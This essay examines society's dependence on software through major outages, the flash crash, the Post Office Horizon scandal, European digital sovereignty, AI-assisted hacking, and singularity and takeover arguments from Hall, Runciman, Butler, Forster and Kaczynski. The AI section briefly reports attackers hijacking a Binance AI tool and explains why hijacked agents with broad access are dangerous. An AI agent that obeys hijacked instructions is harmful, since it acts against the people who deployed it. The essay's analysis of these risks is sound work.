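If spending is a fair guide to workloads, three companies run a bit less than a quarter (63% of 36%) of the work that organisations do on computers. They divide their clouds into dozens of regions that are supposed to fail separately, so one failure should not stop all of this work. But market shares don't show how much organisations depend on suppliers that sell one small product to almost everyone, and in July 2024 one such supplier caused more trouble than any cloud company had.

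### One file, 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells large organisations security software that runs inside the kernel, the core of Windows, where attackers have trouble disabling it. A fault in the kernel crashes the whole computer rather than just one program. CrowdStrike sends the software small files, often several times a day, that describe new kinds of attack to look for.

On 19 July 2024, a new CrowdStrike file instructed the company's software to check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value in the twenty-first position, so the software had never needed to read it. The new file required a check there, which caused the software to read past the end of its list and crash Windows. CrowdStrike's automated checker had passed the file because it was also set up for 21 pieces of information. SecurityWeek listed the mismatch, the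 faulty memory read and the lack of a test for this case among the causes.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026). Microsoft put that at less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working. Vinge had hoped that this kind of variety would prevent all computers from failing together, and here it limited the damage.

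If a computer crashed again before it could download the corrected file, someone had to start it in a restricted mode and delete the bad file by hand. Many computers had encrypted disks and needed a 48-digit key first, and some organisations kept their keys on servers that had also crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crashes began.

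Parametrix, an outage insurer, estimated that the failure cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because it struggled to restore its crew-tracking system. The same file had disabled computers at its main rivals, but they recovered much sooner. How easily a program can be replaced depends partly on how each customer has prepared.

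### Repairs that spread the damage

Amazon's outage in October 2025 began in a system meant to keep its DynamoDB database available. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out DynamoDB and also uses it for its own services. Other computers find the database by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns numerical addresses. One Amazon program drew up plans for these addresses, and three copies of a second program carried them out, so that the work could continue if one copy failed.

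On the night of 19 October, one copy was running unusually slowly and was still working through an old plan when another copy applied a newer one and began deleting outdated plans. The slow copy then replaced the new plan with the old one, and the clean-up deleted the old plan and every address in it. The database was still running, but other software could not find it. Programmers call this a *race condition*, because the result depends on which process finishes first. Amazon described the fault as "latent" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025), meaning it had been there unnoticed.

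Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the whole event lasted fourteen and a half hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and overloaded itself trying to reconnect. Amazon had no established procedure for this. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Snapchat and the software company Atlassian among the affected services. CyberCube, which models such risks for insurers, estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million. Amazon switched off the address automation worldwide until it had fixed the fault.

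In February 2026, a clean-up program also caused an outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web. The program was supposed to remove unused internet addresses but treated an empty value as an instruction to remove them all. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' addresses before engineers stopped it. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) adds that the outage was hard to diagnose because affected customers might not have realised that Cloudflare was involved.

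The engineers at both companies presumably understood each program well enough, but they had not foreseen how the programs would behave together in very rare circumstances.

### Two days in November 2026

The most serious outage of 2026 followed the same pattern. On 12 November, Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook email and Teams messaging, failed around the world. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) describes a preliminary report that traced the failure to a July update affecting gateway servers, which pass users' requests to the email system. The update had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's tests had missed the fault because they used only older, weaker machines, which were less susceptible to it.

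Three ordinary events exposed the fault. Nearly 14% of the gateways' capacity was out of service, which raised the load on the rest by about 16%. Microsoft Teams had switched its traffic to the same gateways about 15 hours earlier. Then North American traffic reached its daily peak, and servers began to freeze.

When a server froze, Microsoft's systems automatically sent its users to other servers. This works well for an isolated breakdown, but here it overloaded the next server, and then the next. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateways had stopped responding, so each remaining gateway would have faced about five times its usual traffic. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the problem but failed for a separate reason.

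Microsoft's engineers took three hours to establish that servers were disappearing, not that traffic was growing. When they restarted servers, those servers froze again as soon as users reached them. The engineers eventually disconnected servers in batches, repaired them and brought them back, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft declared it resolved twelve hours after that, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

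The explanation took even longer. Microsoft needed eight days to settle it, although the company had all the records and every reason to find the cause. Its final report of 20 November (Microsoft, 2026) described the fault as a defect in Windows, in a configuration that only its email service used. The report also attributed the missing capacity to planned maintenance, whereas the preliminary report had mentioned an unrelated issue from the day before.

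About 430 million people use Microsoft 365, and users in more than 70 countries reported problems during a global Microsoft outage. According to openDemocracy (2026), almost all the trusts that run England's public hospitals lost email, and hospitals cancelled some operations, including caesareans. Some medical staff went back to paper records, and police forces asked people to report crimes by telephone. Lowden and Pye (2026), in *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage*, point out that Northern Ireland's health service does not rely mainly on Microsoft, so depending on one supplier to this extent is a choice.

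Other effects were harder to foresee, because few people would think of office software as safety equipment. Okunytė (2026) reported in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* that the outage blocked warnings about chlorine at a German theme park hotel and that 15 guests were injured.

The next afternoon, while Microsoft was still clearing its backlog of email, a network fault spread to 17 of the 22 US centres that control aircraft between airports, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the country for nearly five hours. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though the FAA says the halt did not directly cause all of them. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that some 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds had destabilised the agency's ageing equipment;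 an ordinary web server can handle that many.

The companies involved disagree about the cause. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, blames two kinds of router that could not work together. The maker of the routers where the trouble began says they worked as the installer had configured them.

The ground stop was arguably the worse failure, since office workers without email could still telephone, but passengers without a flight mostly had to wait. Microsoft's outage lasted five times as long and affected far more people and institutions, but the ground stop is better evidence of whether software can be replaced, because nobody had another network to switch to.

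### Faster than people can respond

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, trading programs did great damage while working more or less as their designers intended. According to a joint report American regulators published that September, an investment company started a program at 2.32 in the afternoon to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

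Volume was a poor guide to how many people wanted to buy. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, so the selling program sells 900. If high-frequency trading programs then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, the selling program sells 2,700, although no new buyers have appeared. Something similar happened in one 14-second period, when high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their own holdings by only about 200. The selling program finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

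The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, most of it within minutes. Many trading firms' programs withdrew from the market, and the remaining orders were at absurd prices, so some shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000. At 2.45 the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Prices stopped falling, and by 3 o'clock most shares had returned to sensible values. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices had moved by at least 60%, but trades below that threshold stood, so investors who had sold at half price got nothing back.

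People could not have intervened in time, and five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to read the screen. The pause worked because someone had decided in advance when to impose it. Regulators soon required similar automatic pauses for individual shares, so software now helps protect the market from other software.

People still disagree about what caused the 2010 flash crash. The exchange objected that the selling program accounted for less than 9% of trading while it ran. The official report did not mention Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, but in 2015 prosecutors charged him with manipulating the market that day by placing orders he meant to cancel.

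### The accounts that courts believed

The worst of these failures involved Horizon, an ordinary accounting program that Fujitsu supplied and the British Post Office introduced in 1999. Subpostmasters run most branches as their own small businesses, and the Post Office made them repay any shortfall that Horizon showed.

Some of the shortfalls did not exist. In one case described in a 2019 High Court judgment, a subpostmaster recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen seemed to freeze, and pressing Enter again recorded the same £8,000 three more times. According to Horizon, the branch should have held £24,000 more than it did. A subpostmaster in this position could pay the difference, sign accounts they believed to be wrong, or face an accusation of theft.

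Subpostmasters who went to court had little chance of proving a fault. English prosecutors once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records, but Parliament repealed that rule in 1999. Courts then presumed that computers worked unless there was evidence to the contrary, and that evidence was in logs that subpostmasters could not see. Fujitsu's staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof.

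A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It put the number of people convicted at about 1,000 and found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024, and compensation had passed £1 billion by mid-2025.

Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had authority because the Post Office insisted that it was reliable, the contract made subpostmasters liable for shortfalls, and courts presumed that computers worked correctly. The software was not intelligent or believed to be, and some Fujitsu staff knew about its faults. A society could give the same authority to a much simpler system or a far more capable one.

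### Europe and the foreign off switch

Political decisions, like bugs, can cut customers off from a software supplier. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and in May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft says that it never stopped serving the court itself. Many European officials were not reassured, because the case suggested that an American president could interrupt their work from the United States.

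Synergy estimates that European companies had only about 15% of Europe's cloud market in 2025. American law can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee the company would never have to hand over French citizens' data.

Governments began to act on *digital sovereignty*, meaning control over the digital systems they depend on:

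- The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source programs in October 2025. It expected to save more than €15 million a year in licence fees, though some courts complained about the disruption.
- The International Criminal Court decided in the same month to replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.
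- France announced in January 2026 that its civil servants would give up Teams and Zoom for a state-run video service by 2027.
- The European Commission ran a €180 million tender for cloud services that meet its sovereignty rules, and chose four groups of European suppliers in April 2026. One of the groups includes a joint venture that uses Google's technology.

The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, aims to make cloud providers easier to replace. Providers must help customers leave, and from January 2027 they may not charge them for doing so. The law can do little for customers whose programs use features that only one provider offers.

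These measures are small relative to the market they are meant to change, and they address only one of the risks. A European supplier would not have to obey an American president, but its software would still have bugs. In October 2026 an underground cable fault cut power to one of Google's data centres in London and disrupted banks, courts and hospitals for about six hours. The data centre would have depended on the same cable under a European owner. If governments replace one dominant American supplier with one dominant European one, they gain political control but remain just as exposed to a single faulty update.

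### What AI adds

AI has made it cheaper to exploit the software that society already runs. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate was about eight times that of the spring, and investigators think many of the breaches involved AI.

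The British agency also said that the attacks used no new methods and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. But many organisations had got away with poor security because breaking into each of them took a skilled person's time. If agents can do the work for a few dollars, a small clinic or a town's water company becomes worth attacking. On 5 December the FBI warned that such campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026).

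Thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). Binance's own investigation found that the thieves had prepared for months, holding sham job interviews and hijacking one of Binance's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that hijacking the tool was the only new step and that the others needed no AI.

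An AI tool is useful to a company because it can read many kinds of document and act on what it finds, often with wide access to other systems. The same abilities and access make it worth hijacking. An attacker who takes over a conventional program can usually make it do only what it was written to do, but a general-purpose agent will attempt almost anything its permissions allow. Horizon had authority over people because courts believed its figures, whereas an agent is dangerous because it has authority over other software, which may carry out its requests before anyone has seen them.

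People are also coming to depend on AI. Haranas's list of the ten biggest cloud outages of 2026 includes a series of failures of Anthropic's Claude in August. Microsoft's outage in November disrupted both Anthropic and OpenAI. A company whose programmers rely on AI-written code may be unable to repair its systems during an outage because the AI has stopped too. This is a reasonable worry, but no major failure is known to have happened that way so far.

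### The case against alarm

People usually recover from these failures quickly. They often recover fastest from the most dramatic ones.

| Failure | Time to spread | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Amazon | Almost immediate | 14½ hours |
| Microsoft | Under 2 hours | 24 hours, or 36 including the backlog |
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes | 10 days to reach 99% |
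| Horizon | Years | More than 20 years |

When every screen goes blank, the failure is obvious and everyone wants it fixed. Horizon, by contrast, ruined people for so long because its figures looked normal. The table therefore supports the optimists' case on outages but does little to support their case on authority.

Manual fallbacks also worked better than news reports suggested. During Microsoft's outage, the UK Supreme Court still received documents through its own online portal, and Baltimore's city services ran normally apart from email, according to ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026). CyberCube thought insured losses would probably stay below $100 million, because most businesses can make sales without email and customers could use other channels. The broker Acrisure estimated $700 million. Insured losses understate the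 real cost, since many policies exclude accidental failures or pay only after the first eight to twelve hours. Even so, Parametrix's $5.4 billion estimate for the CrowdStrike failure was less than 2% of the world's daily economic output.

The FAA's halt can also count as a success. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* says the agency acted "out of an abundance of caution", and the system stopped safely instead of guiding aircraft with unreliable information. But a fallback like this protects people only from the failure itself, and they still can't do without the service.

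Software has also made people safer and richer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight had fallen from one in 350,000 boardings around 1970 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, training and regulation contributed, as did software that warns pilots about mountains and other aircraft. In 2016, the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack found that M-Pesa, a mobile money service run by a single company, had lifted about 2% of Kenyan households out of poverty. Kenyans would gain little from depending less on M-Pesa if that meant sending cash with bus drivers again.

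These benefits are the reason people depend on software, so they don't show that the dependence is harmless. The stronger argument is that people have coped with every failure so far, but each of these failures left most other systems running. Hospitals without email still had telephones, and engineers at Amazon and Microsoft still had electricity and working computers. Nobody knows how well the fallbacks would work if several of these systems failed together for a week.

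### The best-documented part

Concentration is the best documented of the five parts. Researchers publish market shares every quarter, and their figures agree closely enough to show that concentration has risen slowly over several years. However, these figures measure money, so they would not have drawn anyone's attention to CrowdStrike.

The extent of society's dependence on software is poorly measured, since workload counts leave out everything that people still do without computers. Evidence about how well people understand the software comes mainly from companies' reports on their own failures, which are detailed but cover only the systems that broke. Evidence about how easily it can be replaced comes from accidents and from migrations such as Schleswig-Holstein's. Haranas cites a survey figure of $1.85 million an hour for a serious outage, but the figure comes from New Relic, which sells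 software for detecting outages.

The clearest case of people treating software as an authority is Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Judges and a public inquiry have examined it for years, in more detail than anyone has examined the other failures. But the general evidence is weaker for this kind of dependence than for any other, because no one counts how often a benefits office, a bank or an employer believes a computer over a person, and most of those disputes never reach a court.

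## Is dependence on software already a kind of singularity?

Several writers have argued that the takeover people fear from superintelligent machines has already happened, or partly happened, without a superintelligence. Most of them mean that governments, companies and markets have taken over. Only J. Storrs Hall argues that software is now completing the takeover.

### Programs that people carry out

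Hall, a computer scientist, made the claim in *ESP*, a short Foresight Institute essay from the Obama years. A program is a set of instructions for an agent, so Hall regards a government or a corporation as a huge program whose individual steps are human acts. His example is Form 1040, the American income tax return. The taxpayer acts as the processor, following instructions such as subtracting one line from another and entering zero if the result is negative. Hall thinks the form could be rewritten in COBOL, an old business programming language, with almost no change of meaning.

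For Hall, the singularity means that the combined system of governments, companies, laws and markets makes the decisions that matter. Computers are taking over this system from people who follow its rules on paper. They replace bank tellers first and bank presidents last, so nobody sees a dramatic seizure of power. Hall expected human figureheads to remain, firmly believing they were in charge.

In a sequel, Foresight Institute's *ESP redux*, he wrote that the singularity could be said to be "halfway here already". He also quoted Bruce Webster, an IT commentator who had noticed that legislation has many of the faults of bad software. New laws extend and refer to old ones, and the more complex a law is, the less likely it is to work as intended. Lanier's account of lock-in would also apply to a tax code almost unchanged.

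Hall passes over an important difference between clerks and programs. A clerk who applies a rule and gets an absurd result can stop and ask somebody, though clerks often don't. A program can do so only if a programmer foresaw the problem. Hall expected the change to make little difference at first and the system to work slightly better. That is probably true of most tax returns, but it was not true of the Post Office's Horizon accounts.

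### A singularity that ended in 1918

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, dates the singularity much earlier, to the industrial revolution, and says it was over by the end of 1918. The title jokingly places the singularity in our past light cone, which contains everything that could have affected us.

Shalizi finds all the expected features of a singularity in the nineteenth century, but calls the idea a "semi-crank pet notion". Technology grew so fast that even geniuses could not predict where it would lead. Old limits of distance and time disappeared, and people embraced a fusion with machines. Markets and bureaucracies appeared as vast, inhuman systems of calculation and control, and drew in more and more of the world. Shalizi describes them as "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence, yet ceaselessly calculating".

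The economic historian Brad DeLong supports the claim that the change was enormous. He writes that even in the oldest professions, the rhythm of a working day is now almost unrecognisable. But in his account the transformation continued until 2010, which makes 1918 look like an arbitrary place to stop.

Shalizi's list contains most of the effects that Vinge predicted but leaves out their cause, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In 1993 Vinge expected a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth", which is a much larger claim than Shalizi's. The people who built railways and telegraphs had the same kind of brain as their grandparents, and they could explain their machines to anyone willing to learn. Shalizi's singularity also ended before electronic computers existed. If he is right, dependence on software is a late consequence of that singularity rather than the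 start of a new one.

### Slow AI and artificial men

Charles Stross has written novels about the singularity but doesn't believe in it. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017, he dismissed it as a religion in disguise, with miracles at all the difficult points in the story. He thought engineers were instead producing tools that optimise themselves and that humans can't understand, but that are no more like a human mind than a Boeing 737 is like a seagull.

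Stross argues that artificial intelligence has existed for centuries in the form of corporations, which he calls "very old, very slow AI's". He dates their arrival to between 1553 and 1844, the year a British law let anyone register a company for a fee. Before that, founders needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. A company is legally a person, pursues goals, and can replace any of its employees, including the chief executive. Whatever it sells, it must bring in revenue to stay in business. Stross compares this to the *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other aim.

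The writer Ted Chiang makes the same comparison (Boing Boing, 2017). On this view, technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are really afraid of their own companies. *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (Mishra, 2025) applies the idea to AI in education.

The comparison explains how an organisation can pursue an aim that none of its members would choose. But a slow AI is much easier to deal with than a fast one, because courts and parliaments have years to respond. Corporations also don't last forever, and Stross mentions that a typical company in the S&P 500 lasted 60 years in the 1950s but now lasts less than 20. He blames mergers, so the pursuit of revenue continues even when the company doesn't, but people can clearly still end an individual company.

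In *The Handover*, the political scientist David Runciman (2023) describes a "First Singularity" that began a few centuries ago, in which economies took off after millennia of near stagnation and life expectancy more than doubled. He credits modern states and corporations, which he regards as machines built out of people. They keep working when their members change, and people can copy them from one country to another. He thinks this is why places as different as Denmark and South Korea can both be rich.

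Runciman starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an artificial man, larger and stronger than a natural one but, he believed, no cleverer. Hobbes thought crowds and parliaments were usually stupider than the people in them, and he preferred even an idiot king to endless fighting over who should rule. Runciman concludes that the state has *superagency*. It acts on a scale no person can match, although its decisions are no wiser than a person's.

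The term "superagency" describes some software well. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, could make the same accounting mistake in branches all over Britain, whereas a bookkeeper who entered the same £8,000 four times would have spoiled only one set of accounts. Courts convicted people on the basis of Horizon's figures.

Runciman thinks AI might cause a second singularity, but he doesn't claim that ordinary software has already caused one. He worries that the power of the state could combine with the power of computers in ways people can't control. But he also sees states and corporations as the best available restraint on AI, as Blake Smith emphasises in a review. That restraint is weaker if state offices can't work without the software they are supposed to restrain.

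The New Statesman (2023) complained that Runciman's detachment sounded like "political quietism". The complaint has some force, because people who think of an institution as a machine may stop asking who made its decisions. Managers at the Post Office, for example, chose to insist that Horizon was reliable. Runciman himself warns against letting states and corporations "off the hook".

### Why people obey simple programs

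In 2000 Lanier suggested how a program could gain authority without being clever. He wrote that Americans arrange their financial lives to suit the "pathetically simplistic" programs that calculate their credit ratings. In his view, they make themselves stupid so that the software will seem smart. For example, some borrow money they don't need because a history of borrowing improves their ratings.

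Lanier connected this to Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought that if the judge can't, people should accept that the computer is intelligent. Lanier pointed out that the human might instead have become less intelligent. He thought computers were already passing small versions of the test every day, when people put up with bad software.

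He is right about the behaviour, but "stupid" is the wrong word for it. A woman who has always paid in cash and wants a mortgage might take out a small loan and repay it on time just to create a credit record. She may think the credit-scoring program is foolish, but she is behaving sensibly, because her bank uses its score and she could lose the chance to buy the house without a record. The program has authority over her because the bank gave it that authority. A far cleverer program would have the same authority if the bank followed it as strictly.

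Lanier also complained that lenders kept trusting the ratings during an epidemic of personal bankruptcies, despite very low unemployment. This is weaker evidence against the ratings than it sounds, because a program could rank borrowers correctly from safest to riskiest while banks lent too much to all of them.

People sometimes defer to software only because objecting is a nuisance. In *Artificial Stupidity*, Cave describes Lanier's irritation when Microsoft Word kept capitalising the last letter of "tele-i", his abbreviation for the tele-immersion project. Lanier knew how to switch the feature off but believed most users didn't. He blamed programmers who imagined computers were turning into creatures with opinions, and he wanted them to take an oath to put the user first, similar to the Hippocratic oath for doctors.

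The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made a similar point in 2015. He said the trouble with present machines is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world", whereas many people fear a future takeover by very clever ones. The University of Washington's *UW CSE's Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future* (2015) reports the remark, which he repeated in his book *The Master Algorithm*. Melanie Mitchell, another AI researcher, later cited it in a New York Times article quoted in Grunberg's *Smart*. She thought the greatest danger was that people would trust AI too much without knowing its limits.

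Three years later, in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*, Domingos argued that handing decisions to AI gives people more control, because it lets them make choices they would otherwise have no time for. He imagined a "digital double" that would research cars for its owner and negotiate with the dealer's software. Both of his statements can be true, because the digital double serves the buyer, while the credit program serves the lender and the borrower can't dismiss it.

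His remark is out of date in one respect, because the best AI systems of 2026 are not stupid by any ordinary standard. But many of the programs that people can't argue with are still simple.

### Six features of a singularity

Software dependence shares some features of the singularity, but not equally.

| Feature | In a society that depends on software | Does it have the feature? |
|---|---|---|
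| Greater-than-human intelligence | Email, accounts and credit scores work without it | Not at all |
| Self-improvement | Software helps people make more software | Partly |
| Speed | Programs act in milliseconds, but dependence grew over decades | Partly |
| Unpredictability | Failures surprise people, who can usually explain them later | Partly |
| Loss of control | People can change a program, but nobody directs the whole | Partly |
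| Difficulty of reversal | One program is replaceable; software in general is not | Fully, for software as a whole |

Judged by intelligence, dependence on software is not a kind of singularity, even though some AI systems now surpass people in some fields. Society came to depend on software before those systems existed, and it would still depend on it if they all disappeared.

Programmers have used software to write software for decades, and AI now does much of the writing. However, dependence on software can deepen even if the software doesn't improve. Suppose a bank branch costs £200,000 a year to run and serves 10,000 customers, or £20 each. If 8,000 of them switch to the bank's app, the branch costs £100 for each remaining customer. The bank closes it, and the last 2,000 have to use the app too. This feedback loop makes the alternative worse without improving the app, and it stops when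 everyone has switched, whereas Good's loop of self-improvement was supposed to continue.

Vinge wrote, in a passage that Blake Elias quotes, that the change might come "in the blink of an eye". Software can fail that quickly, as it did in the flash crash of 2010. But the crash ended within the hour and did not lead to a faster one the next day. The pace that matters for a singularity is how quickly society changes, and people took about half a century to hand this much of their work to computers.

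Unpredictability alone is weak evidence of a singularity, since the weather is unpredictable too. People depend on software largely because it does the same thing every time. When it fails, engineers can normally work out why, though Microsoft needed eight days to do so in November 2026. Vinge expected a worse situation, in which human models would no longer work at all.

Elias argues that technological growth is already beyond human control, because society shapes individuals more than they shape it and no one directs society. By that standard, the English language and the price of bread have always been out of control too. He also offers a better test, which is whether technology would keep going if everybody vanished. At present it wouldn't, because data centres would rust, factories would stop, and driverless taxis would run low on charge with nobody to direct them. People have lost a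 good deal of control over software, mostly passively, but it still depends on them.

Dependence on software most resembles a singularity in how hard it is to reverse. Schleswig-Holstein could replace Microsoft's email, but no modern state could go back to having no software at all without terrible harm. The same is true of sewers and fertiliser, however, and nobody would mistake those for a singularity, so complete dependence on a technology is not enough to make it one.

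### Vinge's objection

Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence, the first feature in the table, the essence of the singularity. By that definition, dependence on software without such intelligence is not a singularity, even if it has the other five features.

Hall's first essay concedes that the singularity in Vinge's original sense was purely a matter of machine intelligence. A few years earlier, his definition in *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (Hall, 2006) had also required minds significantly greater than human, controlling so many essential processes that people could no longer predict what would happen next. He added that corporations were already using decision-support programs that no manager understood. Such programs may control essential processes, but that satisfies only half of his definition.

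The best argument that dependence on software is already a kind of singularity comes from Vinge's list of routes to one. He suggests that large computer networks "and their associated users" might wake up as a superhuman intelligence. Since that intelligence would consist partly of people, a company together with its software could qualify. An aircraft maker with good design programs, for example, can design a modern airliner, which no engineer could do alone. But nobody has said how to tell whether an organisation has woken up.

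This blurs the line, but organisations were outperforming their members long before 1993, and Vinge still placed the first superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. If every capable organisation counts as a superhuman intelligence, the singularity is centuries old, as Shalizi and Runciman say, and software did not cause it. If the singularity also requires something to wake up, there is no sign that the world's email and accounting systems have done so.

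Dependence on software is therefore not a kind of singularity in Vinge's sense. Calling the singularity "halfway here" is also misleading, because it suggests that the other half will follow. A society could depend on software for centuries without producing a mind more intelligent than those of its members.

### Butler, Forster and Joy

People worried about depending on machines long before anyone wrote about a technological singularity. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, later known for the novel *Erewhon*, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name "Cellarius". The letter applied Darwin's theory to machinery, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published. Butler wrote that watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction.

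Butler predicted that machines would succeed people and treat them fairly kindly, as people treat horses and dogs. The machines would still need human beings to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce, since machines that could reproduce on their own seemed a long way off. Meanwhile, more people every day were spending their lives tending machines. Butler thought machines could become supreme without intellect, because their "self-regulating, self-acting power" would do for them what intellect had done for people.

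Butler ended by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. If anyone replied that this was impossible, he argued, that would prove "that our servitude has commenced in good earnest". He was at least half joking, and the proof doesn't work as it stands, because people can't give up farming either, and that doesn't make them servants. But his picture of mutual dependence describes software in 2026 quite well, since people and software can't do without each other. Those who fear gradual disempowerment think software may stop needing people.

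In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined this dependence becoming complete. People in the story live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation. Its long-dead designers left full instructions, but each of their successors has mastered only a part, and "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". The better people know their own duties, the less they understand their neighbours'. A Central Committee announces each new development without having caused it, and nobody admits that the Machine is out of hand. Eventually it breaks down and the people who depend on it die, though none of this requires the Machine to be clever or hostile.

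The best-known modern version of this argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Kaczynski wrote that people might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they would have to accept every decision the machines made. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage in April 2000 in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He had found it in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where readers learn who wrote it only after turning the page. One of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy considered his actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

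Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more decisions because the results were better. In time, the decisions needed to keep society running would become too complex for people to make, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". He assumed superintelligent machines that could do everything better than people, but this kind of dependence doesn't require them. A hospital will hand over its staff rota to a program that is good at rotas and nothing else, and after enough such decisions it may be unable to run without such programs.

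Joy's own fears were mainly about robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines that could copy themselves. When he described his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis meant to be reassuring, but Kaczynski had described the same gradual change and adjustment.

This older tradition fits the recent failures better than the singularity does. Like the people in Forster's story, the engineers who ran Amazon's and Microsoft's systems knew their own parts better than the whole, and none of the failures happened because a machine had surpassed human intelligence.

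Forster's version is still too bleak. Engineers repaired those systems within about a day, so a group can understand enough to fix a machine that none of its members understands completely. Governments in Europe also say openly that they depend too much on foreign software, and some have started to act.

The Horizon scandal fits this pattern less well, because the subpostmasters had not drifted into trusting the program. Many of them said it was wrong, but the Post Office and the courts forced its figures on them. Their position was closer to that of Lanier's borrowers with their banks than to anything in Butler or Forster.

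None of the three writers is much help with AI that speeds up AI research, either. Butler noticed in 1863 that people were already using machines to make other machines, but he thought the day when machines would do this by themselves was very remote. Good and Vinge are still the better guides to that possibility.

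## Does talk of the singularity help with today's software problems?

Talk of the singularity can affect today's software even if a singularity never comes, because it influences what people worry about and what governments and companies fund. Critics say it draws attention away from harm that software already does, makes people tolerate bad programs while they wait for much better ones, and presents the companies building AI as the only people who can save everyone. Researchers have run experiments to test the complaint about attention, and the results mostly go against it.

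### Does fear of the future crowd out the present?

An *existential risk* is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line to dispute it. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, made the same complaint as *Nature* at greater length in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025). He writes about warehouse workers whose handheld devices choose their routes and monitor their toilet breaks, and about border agencies that use AI to judge asylum seekers' credibility from their voices. None of this requires superintelligence. He thinks forecasts of superintelligence make reform look pointless, since few people will bother to reorganise the workplace if they expect work to disappear.

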